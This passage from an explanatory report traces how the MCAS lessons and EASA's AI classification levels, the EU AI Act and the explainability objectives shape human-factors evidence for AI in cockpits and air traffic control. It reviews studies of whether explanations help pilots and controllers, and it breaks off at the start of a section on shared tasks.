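Boeing redesigned MCAS to depend less on the pilots. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only if they agree. It acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The redesign follows the JATR-endorsed principle of designing out hazards where possible before relying on pilots to deal with them.

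In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Three of its sections deal directly with the human-factors problems in the MAX case:

- Section 115 directs the FAA to require manufacturers that modify an existing design to assess significant changes using realistic pilot response times. They must also give the FAA the assumptions behind the assessment.
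- Section 116 bars the FAA from certifying a new large aircraft after December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first.
- Section 126 calls for human-factors research, including tools to check assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.

In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting approval, from section 116. In return, it required additional safety features on the MAX, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

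The FAA's new rule on system safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024. The JATR had urged the FAA to speed up this work, which dated back to an advisory committee's proposals in 2001. Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) reports that the rule addressed four long-standing NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations. The rule was not primarily a response to the MAX. As AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) explains, the revised requirements for safety assessments apply to companies seeking type certification, so they do not automatically reopen the assessments of aircraft already in service.

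In 2024, the FAA also issued a new circular on system design, which replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing had used. Applicants may still assume that the crew will complete an action, but they must first make the circular's checks on recognition and workload.

A separate FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), extended the requirement for formal programmes to find and control hazards to more organisations, including aircraft manufacturers. The JATR had suggested such programmes as one way to make safety reviews independent of the design teams.

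### What remains to be done

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. Three asked it to make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the possible alerts in mind, require the same for other large aircraft with US approval, and notify foreign regulators. The other four called for more lasting changes:

| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-13 | Develop robust tools and methods for validating assumptions about pilot recognition and response |
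| A-19-14 | Write those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already allows |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that help pilots identify the most important failure |
| A-19-16 | Require those tools on large aircraft |

The 2024 rule and circular do not fully meet these four requests. The circular calls for more evidence about the crew than the NTSB found in the MAX assessment, but it still relies on expert judgement rather than the standardised method the NTSB wanted. Section 116 partly meets the request for better alerting, but only for newly certified designs.

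The JATR recommended that the FAA base assumed pilot response times on scientific studies, and that manufacturers justify a time for each failure, taking all the accompanying alerts into account. Test pilots would then wait that long before acting. The JATR also wanted tests of what happens when pilots do not behave as assumed, for example when they fail to trim the aircraft back fully. It found no research supporting the three-second wait in the FAA's 2014 autopilot circular, which matters for any company that relies on that figure for an AI function.

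## How does Europe decide which AI functions need new human-factors evidence?

The MCAS case showed that the way a company classifies a function early in a project can determine whether anyone studies the pilots at all. EASA's scheme for AI also begins with classification. The applicant assigns the system a level, which determines which human-factors guidance applies on top of the existing rules. A separate scale, based on how much harm a failure could cause, determines how rigorous the evidence must be.

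The scheme comes from the second issue of EASA's non-binding concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA has since based formal proposals on it, but they are not yet final.

### Who decides and who can override

EASA built the scale on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying it out. The more of this sequence the AI takes on, the higher its level. At Level 2 and above, the level also depends on how far the end user can check and override the AI. The end user is whoever works with the system in operation, such as a pilot, a controller or a maintenance engineer. The examples below are EASA's.

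| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Detecting nearby aircraft and showing them to the pilot |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Proposing the best diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions, and may make decisions, under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
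| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under the user's supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in when alerted | Limited | Drones in a fleet that one person supervises |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 2A, the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the AI makes some decisions fairly independently, but the pilot can still intervene in any action. In EASA's example of a descent, the AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. The two can redistribute tasks during the flight, whereas at 2A the designer fixes the division of work in advance. At 3A,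 the person can override only selected decisions, when safety or security requires it.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed a Level 0, which the 2024 scheme did not have. It covers AI that gathers and analyses information but does not interact directly with an end user and has no link to decision-making. A model that cleans up sensor data for another computer might be an example.

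The applicant must propose and justify the level. EASA tells applicants to consider the whole task a person performs with the AI. Splitting the system into small functions could make the level too high. For example, a vision system makes many internal choices that no pilot is meant to supervise. If a system has several functions, the highest level applies to the whole system. That level stays the same throughout the flight, even when the AI is only giving advice. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

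### What each level adds

A table in the concept paper sets out how much EASA expects each level to change people's work, and what new guidance would follow.

EASA expects no change at Level 1A, so it relies on existing guidance such as AMC 25.1302. One of its Level 1A examples is a tool that uses AI to analyse climb profiles and help controllers check whether a climbing aircraft will come into conflict with others. Relying on existing guidance works less well on the ground because, as EASA acknowledges, European air traffic rules contain no equivalent human-factors requirements for equipment.

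At Level 1B, EASA expects a medium change because the pilot has to judge a recommendation. The new guidance on explanations covers how detailed they should be and when they should appear.

EASA also expects a medium change at 2A, but wants considerably more new guidance. The pilot needs explanations and feedback on what the AI has decided or done. EASA would adapt its existing requirements and develop criteria for new kinds of interface, human-AI teaming, and dividing roles and tasks. Designers would also have to weigh the value of a fuller explanation against the mental effort of understanding it.

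EASA expects a high degree of change at Level 2B, because the person and the AI would share strategies and negotiate. The guidance falls into the same categories as at Level 2A, but the AI has to do more to meet it. EASA concedes that such mixed teams bring a complexity that "we are not able to fully comprehend as of today". At Level 3A, it expects a very high degree of change, including changes to the job itself, and further guidance beyond that for Level 2. At Level 3B, it sees no need for explanations during operation, since there would be no end user.

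EASA labels the ratings in this table "anticipated". The "no change" rating at Level 1A matters most for products close to the market. The difference between 1A and 1B can be small. EASA counts a prediction as information, so a display that forecasts which airports will be in fog when the aircraft arrives would be Level 1A. If the display also ranked those airports as places to divert to, it would be Level 1B. A crew short of fuel might rely on the forecast as heavily as on the ranking, and an error in either could lead them to the wrong airport.

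### How safety criticality changes the burden

Aircraft engineers already give each component a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. Higher levels require more rigorous development and checking. EASA uses these levels to adjust its expectations for AI.

The concept paper lists objectives, such as defining how the end user and the AI divide the work. For each objective, it specifies the relevant AI levels and how strictly the objective applies at each assurance level. Depending on the objective and the assurance level, the applicant must meet the objective and show that someone independent has checked the work, must only meet the objective, or may choose whether to meet it.

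The AI level and the assurance level are largely independent. EASA points out that a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. For example, a camera system that shows pilots where the runway is only provides information, but a false indication close to the ground could be disastrous. Its maker would face stricter engineering objectives than the maker of a harmless 1A system, but would still not have to follow the principles for explanations, because those apply only from Level 1B up, however critical the function is.

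EASA's September 2026 paper suggests a way to close this gap. It says the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". Reliance is closer to what matters for human factors than the formal division of authority, since a pilot can have full authority over a system and still depend on it completely. But reliance is harder to establish in advance because it develops with use.

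For now, EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be, because it has little operational experience with its own guidance. For the most critical uses, it also does not yet have methods for showing that an applicant has met some of the harder objectives. It would initially accept aircraft components trained on labelled examples only at assurance levels C and D, and components that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. Engineers can normally develop a component to a lower assurance level if the design of the wider system protects against its failure, but EASA does not want them to do this for items within an AI component.

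The limit is stricter for air traffic software, which has its own scale. The concept paper matches the second-highest grade on that scale to level C for aircraft. EASA would accept level C in an aircraft but not the corresponding grade in a control centre.

EASA's limit depends partly on assumptions about people. A "major" failure normally corresponds to assurance level C, and Boeing graded MCAS "major" based on its assumption about pilots. A company could similarly bring a learned function under the limit by assuming that the crew will catch the function's mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the function is more critical than its assurance level suggests and should not have qualified.

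### When a suggestion becomes an action

The boundary between 1B and 2A determines whether an applicant has to deal with the new criteria for interaction and teaming. EASA's diversion assistant shows that this boundary can be hard to draw.

Suppose the assistant lists three airports, with reasons, and the pilot chooses one and enters the new route into the flight computer. This is clearly 1B, because the AI supports a decision and the pilot carries it out.

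If the designer adds an "accept" button, the pilot still chooses the airport, but pressing the button enters the route automatically. EASA states that 2A includes systems that carry out a course of action automatically "even when the decision is taken by the end user", which would make this version 2A. But a note in the same part of the paper allows some automatic action at Level 1 without changing the classification. EASA's examples of 1B also include a system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to validate or amend, which is similar to an "accept" button.

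These statements may be consistent if the level depends on which part of the system carries out the action. EASA excludes tasks performed by conventional subsystems from the classification. If ordinary software enters the route after the pilot accepts it, the learned component has only given advice, and the assistant could stay at 1B. If the learned component enters the route itself, the assistant would be 2A. The pilot would see the same screen and press the same button in both cases, so it is hard to see why the human-factors evidence should differ. EASA's rule for doubtful cases points to 2A.

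In another version, the assistant starts the diversion by itself after thirty seconds unless the pilot cancels it. This is more clearly 2A. It resembles EASA's example of an AI that continues with an automatic landing when the aircraft reaches the height at which the crew must decide whether to land, while the pilot can still abandon the approach.

The biggest change for the pilot is between the second and third versions. If the pilot is busy or has not noticed the suggestion, the button version does nothing, but the timer version turns the aircraft. Yet EASA's scheme could put both versions in 2A, and it gives the pilot "full" authority in all three. "Full" authority describes what the design allows the pilot to do. The Lion Air crew could also have stopped MCAS at any time with two switches. The applicant would have to test whether a pilot will notice, understand and intervene within thirty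 seconds.

### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

EASA's scheme has to fit with the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI in all sectors. Article 14 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and decide not to use it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on a system.

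Article 14 of the AI Act affects certified aircraft systems only indirectly, through Article 108. Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation, the EU law under which the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules. As reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it provides that when the Commission adopts such rules for AI systems that are safety components, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account".

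The duty therefore falls on the Commission, and Article 14 will apply to companies seeking approval only in the form that future aviation rules give it. The phrase "taken into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom, which it may need at Level 3B, where no end user would oversee the AI during the flight.

In July 2026, the EU made three relevant changes to these provisions through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

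The EU postponed the obligations for high-risk AI so that standards and support measures would be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither date is a deadline for cockpit functions, because those depend on the timetable for aviation's own rules. Article 108 of the AI Act has applied since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*.

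It also extended the duty beyond the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones that Article 108 originally covered. An annotated edition of the new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, shows that seven more articles of the Basic Regulation now contain the same duty, starting with Article 27, which concerns aircrew. The Commission will therefore have to consider human oversight when it writes rules for the people who use AI as well as for the equipment. The legislators described this as a technical correction and left aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

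Finally, the Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance no longer count as high-risk, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the European transport partnership ERTICO. A company might therefore argue that a Level 1 assistant for choosing fuel-saving altitudes only optimises performance, so Article 108 would not cover it. EASA's concept paper, however, covers any system whose improper functioning would reduce safety. If EASA keeps that broader scope in its final rules, the argument would not help the company much.

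### From concept paper to rules

EASA is turning the concept paper into rules through project RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA will first write a general framework that responds to the AI Act, then acceptable means of compliance and guidance for that framework. It will then adapt the rules for the fields named in Article 108, followed by the rules for other fields, such as airports. The terms list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA may need to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

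The first result was notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for public comment on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to "detailed specifications" with associated means of compliance and guidance, which EASA can issue itself. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven AI, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported, and is meant to prepare for requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. EASA told the training publisher Halldale that the most significant change was a single framework for trustworthy AI across all aviation sectors (*Navigating the Runway*).

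EASA has also been reconsidering where some human-factors issues belong. Its 2024 concept paper dealt with over-reliance under ethics and asked applicants to ensure that a system "bears no risk" of creating it, which no test could prove. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, showed over-reliance moving to the human-factors guidance. The move makes sense because applicants can at least partly measure over-reliance with pilots in a simulator.

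Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to each field of aviation. It had planned to do so in 2026, according to its announcement of the first proposal, reposted by Avionics and Testing Innovations as *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The second proposal matters more for a cockpit applicant because it should show how the general framework will fit with specific rules such as 25.1302.

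EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June and held a consultation on it until 12 August. The proposed issue adds Level 3 and further AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA still listed the issue as proposed on 5 December 2026.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it means for an applicant |
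|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law; high-risk obligations postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Reaches certified aircraft systems through aviation rules |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding since 27 July 2026, extended by the Digital Omnibus | Obliges the Commission, not the applicant |
| Concept paper, second issue | Published in March 2024; exploratory | Not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects |
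| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed; comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September | An indication of future requirements |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026; not published by 10 September | Should adapt the rules for each field |
| Concept paper, third issue | Proposed; consultation closed on 12 August 2026 | Early guidance on Level 3 |

A company seeking approval for a cockpit assistant today must therefore comply with 25.1302, the other existing rules and any special conditions. It knows roughly what the general rules will require but cannot yet be sure that its evidence will satisfy them.

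### Forecasts and approvals

Most manufacturers plan to introduce AI in the same order as EASA's three main levels, starting with assistance, then teaming, then greater autonomy. One specialist quoted by Halldale did not expect approval for more advanced AI until 2050, and suggested that flight schools concentrate on Level 1 in the meantime.

EASA's timetable has slipped slightly. In March 2024 it expected to publish guidance on Level 3 within two years, but the proposed version took two years and three months to appear. According to Waller, the current phase of consolidating guidance and writing rules runs until 2027.

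Approvals lag behind guidance. EASA reported in 2023 that it was applying its concept papers to certification projects, but its September 2026 paper names no approved cockpit system at any level. In that paper, EASA describes AI for assisting pilots and controllers as "already being explored" and expects near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". EASA published its Level 2 guidance more than two years ago and has now drafted guidance on Level 3, so it has had little chance to learn from approved Level 1 systems before moving on. Writing guidance early gives designers time to plan for it, but it also means that EASA's expectations about how each level will change pilots' work have had little testing in service.

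The systems shown at EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September 2026 give an idea of what may come first. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition there. One was FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker and the software is meant to make its reasoning traceable to the crew. On that description it would be Level 1B, and Kairós would have to show that pilots can use its explanations to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

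## What must an AI system explain to the person using it?

The second issue of EASA's concept paper asks applicants for two kinds of explanation. One helps engineers and accident investigators understand how the machine-learning model works and where it goes wrong. The other, which EASA calls operational explainability, tells pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers enough about a particular output to decide what to do with it. The ten objectives for operational explainability (EXP-10 to EXP-19) are exploratory and not binding, and they apply from Level 1B upwards.

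### Explanations for engineers and investigators

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are for people who work on the system before or after its use. The applicant should identify these people, state what each group needs to understand, and choose methods to explain it. For a camera system that finds runways, one method is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. If the map highlighted the grass beside the runway instead of the runway, engineers would suspect that the network had learned the wrong cue.

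EASA expects to need this kind of explanation at every AI level, including 1A. The explanation does not replace evidence that the model performs well. EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, the process applicants use to show that a trained model does what its makers intended.

Some of these objectives also produce information for the pilot. The system should calculate a confidence level for its output and monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain. It should check the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, because the training data may lack an unusual combination of permitted conditions.

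The applicant must also provide a way to record what the system did. Airlines would use the recordings to monitor safety in daily operation, and manufacturers would use them to check whether conditions in service had drifted from what they assumed. Accident investigators would need to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find out when communication between the AI and the user broke down. This may require images of what the user was doing at the workstation, and in an aircraft the memory that stores the recordings has to survive a crash.

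A display that helps an engineer can hinder a controller. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an AI agent with a detailed timeline that links each conflict between aircraft to the strategy the agent chose and the changes it made to the aircraft's plans. Instructors and controllers would study the timeline after a training scenario, because that much detail would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2025) also separate operational from engineering transparency, for uncrewed air traffic. Participants who were asked to group the elements of their design produced groupings that closely matched their scheme.

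### What the user should be told

EASA wants AI systems to explain their outputs because users lose track of a system's logic as it takes over more decisions. Under EXP-10, the applicant assesses the need to explain each output that matters to the user's tasks. EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous. The user should perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of the task, and be able to act on them.

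EXP-12 concerns relevance. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can use it to assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. It suggests six kinds of content. For an assistant that recommends a diversion airport, they might look like this:

- the goal, such as landing as soon as possible
- the assumptions and context behind the training, such as a data set with few mountain airports
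- the reasoning, including how much weight each factor received
- the circumstances the system took into account, such as a closed runway
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the source of the data.

EASA explains why the source of an AI's information matters by comparing the AI with a second pilot. Two pilots who get their weather from different sources may disagree without knowing why, so each needs to know which source the other is using.

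EXP-13 covers how detailed an explanation should be. A detailed explanation may give the user the best understanding, but it takes mental effort to process and can slow the user down in a critical situation. A very short one may leave the user unable to follow what the system is doing. EASA asks for a trade-off between the two but gives no method for finding it, only three factors to consider. Novices may need more detail than experts, people under time pressure need less than people with time to spare, and users who distrust the system may ask for more than those who trust it.

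The last factor could work against safety. A pilot who trusts the assistant too much will be content with a short explanation, and a designer who follows EASA's reasoning could provide one. But this pilot has the most to gain from seeing, for example, that the assistant relied on an old weather report. EASA is describing what users will accept, which may differ from what they need to catch a mistake.

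Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the level of detail in explanations where a system allows customisation. EASA describes three ways to set that level. The designer can choose a default, users can set their own preference, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits the designer has fixed.

### Before, during or after the action

Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when explanations will be available, and under EXP-16, the applicant should provide a way to get an explanation, or more detail, on request.

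Training provides some of the explanation before the flight. Pilots who have learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour for themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

During the flight, the timing of an explanation depends on what the system is about to do. EASA's example is an AI that can lower the landing gear. The system should tell the crew beforehand, whether or not they have to acknowledge the message, because lowering the gear will affect the aircraft's performance. Otherwise, the crew would notice the aircraft slowing down and might start looking for a fault. Advance notice also avoids startling them and gives them time to prepare.

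The system can give information about long-term strategy while it is deciding or acting. It can also give explanations afterwards, for instance because the user asks or the designer wants to update the user's understanding of the situation. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when a situation is time-critical.

Recommendations about when an AI should explain an action can conflict. EASA says that the more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action, but time-critical actions call for an explanation afterwards. If an AI has to turn the aircraft immediately to avoid another one, the turn is both tactical and time-critical. An explanation given after the turn cannot help the pilot stop a mistaken turn, so the applicant would have to rely on training and the system's reliability.

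### Validity and warnings

Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA does not elaborate or suggest a means of compliance, although this may be the hardest objective to meet with a neural network. A network does not give reasons for its answers, so engineers usually generate the explanation with a second method that estimates which inputs mattered. This estimate can be wrong even when the answer is right. A pilot could then accept correct advice because of a wrong explanation and apply the same reasoning on later flights.

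The last two objectives cover what happens when the monitoring detects a problem. EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include procedures for these cases. A display that reads "confidence low" is little use if pilots haven't learned whether to ignore the recommendation, check it or switch the system off. Under EXP-19, users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

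The two kinds of monitoring complement each other. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially when an input is unlike anything in its training data. A check on the inputs may catch such a case. If both miss it, the user gets no warning, and the ordinary explanation is the only thing on the display that might reveal the error.

### Where the newer drafts stand

Both of EASA's more recent drafts cover explanations. According to Halldale, explainability is a key element of the framework in NPA 2025-07, the formal proposal from November 2025. The proposal would turn exploratory guidance on explainability into detailed specifications. Its text is on EASA's website.

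The proposed third issue of the concept paper can be downloaded from EASA's consultation page. EASA's announcement describes additions to the scope and mentions no changes to EXP-10 to EXP-19, but the additions raise new questions about explanations. At Level 3, the user may be somewhere else and may have to step in after an alert, so they would need to learn what has been happening as well as why the AI chose its latest action.

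In its paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA said only that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". An applicant who plans around the 2024 objectives should compare them with both drafts, since EASA may still change the wording.

### When an explanation should lower trust

A good explanation helps the user judge how much to trust a recommendation, although people often treat explanations as a way to increase trust. If the diversion assistant's explanation shows that it used a two-hour-old weather report, the pilot should trust that recommendation less.

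Explanations should aim to match the user's trust to how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. EASA's guidance partly recognises this. It notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust, and that trust also depends on factors such as the user's training, experience with the system, and whether the system does what the user expects. Elsewhere, though, it treats reduced trust as a problem and suggests giving explanations after an action to "reinforce trust".

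*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers who became more critical as they saw more. The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers watched two agents direct simulated traffic and said aloud what they thought. Hawk follows rules and plans only the next instruction, while Falcon looks for the best combination of plans for several aircraft at once. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that the agent treated as relevant. Falcon's display also showed the routes Falcon had planned.

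The markings helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers judged Hawk too cautious because the difference in speed was only 12 knots, at which it takes five minutes to gain one nautical mile. In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why. One controller described building up an "increasing amount of negativity" as an agent repeated a mistake.

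More information was not always easier to use. The controllers saw the benefit of Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's, as EASA's trade-off predicts. The findings are preliminary, and the paper reports neither the number of controllers nor any measurements. Even so, they show the danger of judging explanations by a trust questionnaire, because a display that helped controllers notice poor work could score worse than one that hid it.

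### Do explanations help?

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. The study tested 21 people at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years' operational experience, most of them now instructors, and ten were students about to finish their training. The participants used two kinds of display to view an algorithm's proposals for keeping aircraft apart.

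The "black box" display showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the minimum distance between the aircraft. The "heat map" display also showed the good and bad alternatives that the algorithm had explored. In one example, a controller could see that one aircraft could continue or, less efficiently, turn left, while two others had to turn left to stay safe.

The researchers estimated mental workload from the brain's electrical activity. With the heat map, both experts and students had a lower workload and were more willing to use the system. This suggests that a fuller display does not always take more effort to use. A controller who sees only a solution may have to work out the alternatives mentally, and the heat map may have saved that work.

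But the hypotheses were about workload, acceptance and intention to use the system. None was about whether controllers could tell a good solution from a bad one, as EXP-12 requires. A display that makes people comfortable with every proposal could produce the same results.

Earlier studies were less encouraging. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reviews several, and in two of them controllers preferred the black box. One of the two, by Hurter and colleagues, compared a black box with a heat map and a more elaborate "story board". Hurter also co-authored the 2026 experiment, which used the same kind of displays, so the different outcomes are hard to explain. The measures differed, and with groups as small as the one in Toulouse, chance may have played a part.

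The European project MAHALO found that showing air traffic controllers more of the automation's reasoning had no effect on acceptance, agreement or workload. The displays ranged from a simple line on the screen to a diagram of possible solutions with a table explaining what the automation was doing, when, how and why. The project also varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts, and this did affect the results.

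Another European project, ARTIMATION, tested explanations of predicted take-off delays. It used three methods to calculate which factors increased or reduced the delay, and showed the results as coloured bars. Controllers preferred one method but criticised all three for not explaining why the factors mattered operationally. An explanation can therefore be clear enough to satisfy EXP-11 but may still not satisfy EXP-12.

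Fennedy and colleagues then interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about why they would want explanations from an imaginary AI that proposes a way to resolve a conflict in busy traffic. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six had a strong need for them when learning from the AI, or when it gave different advice in two similar cases. The controllers were less likely to want an explanation when they already agreed with the AI.

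These answers describe an imaginary system, but they suggest that much of the demand for explanations is for use after the event. They also point to a gap in EXP-16, because explanations on request are most likely to help a user who is already suspicious. If a controller and an AI both overlook a slow climb, for example, the controller would agree with the advice and have no reason to ask for an explanation that might expose the error.

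Research in other fields is similarly mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanations. In two of them, heat maps helped people understand the AI's reasoning in complex visual tasks, but one also reported a higher mental load and the other slower work.

The aviation studies have two further limits as evidence for cockpit AI. First, they involved controllers, whose displays and tasks differ from those of pilots. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) does deal with pilots, and considers AI that supports them as they work towards a decision instead of presenting a finished recommendation. Second, none of Hawk, Falcon and the Toulouse algorithm was a trained neural network. The Toulouse algorithm searches through possible routes, so a display can show the routes it tried. For a neural network, engineers would first have to establish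 that the explanation is true.

### Could a system fail?

Several of the objectives ask the applicant to "define" or "characterise" something, which a company could do on paper without involving a single pilot. Still, each objective implies some result that would count against the applicant. EASA does not list such results, but they could look like this:

| Objective | A result that would show failure |
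|---|---|
| EXP-10, need | Pilots act on an output that the applicant's analysis left out |
| EXP-11, clarity | Pilots misread the explanation |
| EXP-12, relevance | Pilots are no better at telling right advice from wrong |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14, detail | Pilots cannot take in the explanation in the time they have |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16, timing and requests | The explanation arrives after the pilot has had to decide |
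| EXP-17, validity | Changing the factor that the explanation cites makes no difference to the output |
| EXP-18, procedures | Trained pilots do not know what to do when confidence drops |
| EXP-19, unsafe conditions | The warning comes too late for the pilot to correct the problem |

Relevance is the most important of these, and an applicant could test it by including wrong recommendations in a simulator trial. Suppose pilots receive diversion advice that is sometimes wrong in a way the explanation should reveal, such as because it relies on an outdated weather report. One group sees only the advice, and two other groups each see a different explanation with it.

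| Display | Pilots accept correct advice | Pilots accept wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| With explanation A | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| With explanation B | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Explanation A makes pilots more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice, and they would probably say that they trust the system more. But they distinguish correct advice from wrong advice slightly less well than pilots who saw no explanation, so explanation A is not relevant by EASA's definition. Explanation B is relevant, although it does not increase the use of correct advice. If pilots without an explanation already rejected nearly all the wrong advice, the test could not show much benefit from either explanation, and the applicant would have to reconsider the explanation's purpose under EXP-10.

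Researchers already use measures of this kind. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines whether people should choose how much a system reveals, and measures their trust, their workload and how accurately they use the automation. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends measuring whether trust is well calibrated, not just how high it is, as well as when pilots intervene and how they recover from a system error. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports an online study in which 100 people watched replays of real drives in Las Vegas. The researchers paused the replays and asked questions to test what participants had understood about the situation.

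Engineers can test whether an explanation is valid without involving pilots. If the assistant's explanation for ranking an airport first is light crosswinds, they can increase the crosswind in the input and run the assistant again. The airport might still rank first for other reasons, but its score should fall. If the score does not change, the explanation was false, even if pilots found it convincing.

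EASA does not specify how much better pilots must become at recognising wrong advice, or how many false explanations it would tolerate. Since applicants propose their own means of compliance, a company could put a figure in its certification programme and agree it with EASA before testing begins. If it sets the figure only after testing, almost any improvement could pass as evidence that an explanation is relevant.

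## What is asked of an AI system that shares tasks with a pilot or controller?

The second issue of EASA's concept paper also contains 34 human-factors objectives (HF-01 to HF-34). Besides explanations, they cover what a system should register about the situation, how it should raise a disagreement, how people can talk to it, and how it should handle errors and failures. Like the rest of the paper, they are exploratory and not binding.

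| Objectives | Subject |
|---|---|
| HF-01 to HF-03 | The system's data on the situation, and sharing it with the user |
| HF-04 to HF-09 | Cross-checks, alternative solutions, poor decisions, reassigning tasks |
| HF-10 to HF-16 | Speech |
| HF-17 to HF-20 | Gestures |
| HF-21 to HF-25 | Switching between speech, gestures, screens and controls |
| HF-26 to HF-30 | Human error |
| HF-31 to HF-34 | System failures |

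EASA wrote the first nine objectives for Level 2B, where the user and the system pursue a common goal and can reassign tasks as they go, although its guidance on HF-04 also refers to Level 2A. Nobody has yet tried the objectives on a system in service. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) note in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that no AI system with a medium level of automation is active in aviation operations. The candidates are still research projects. EASA's 2025 AI conference featured digital assistants from Collins and Honeywell and an automatic taxiing system that Boeing was investigating (EASA, 2025).

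### A shared picture of the flight

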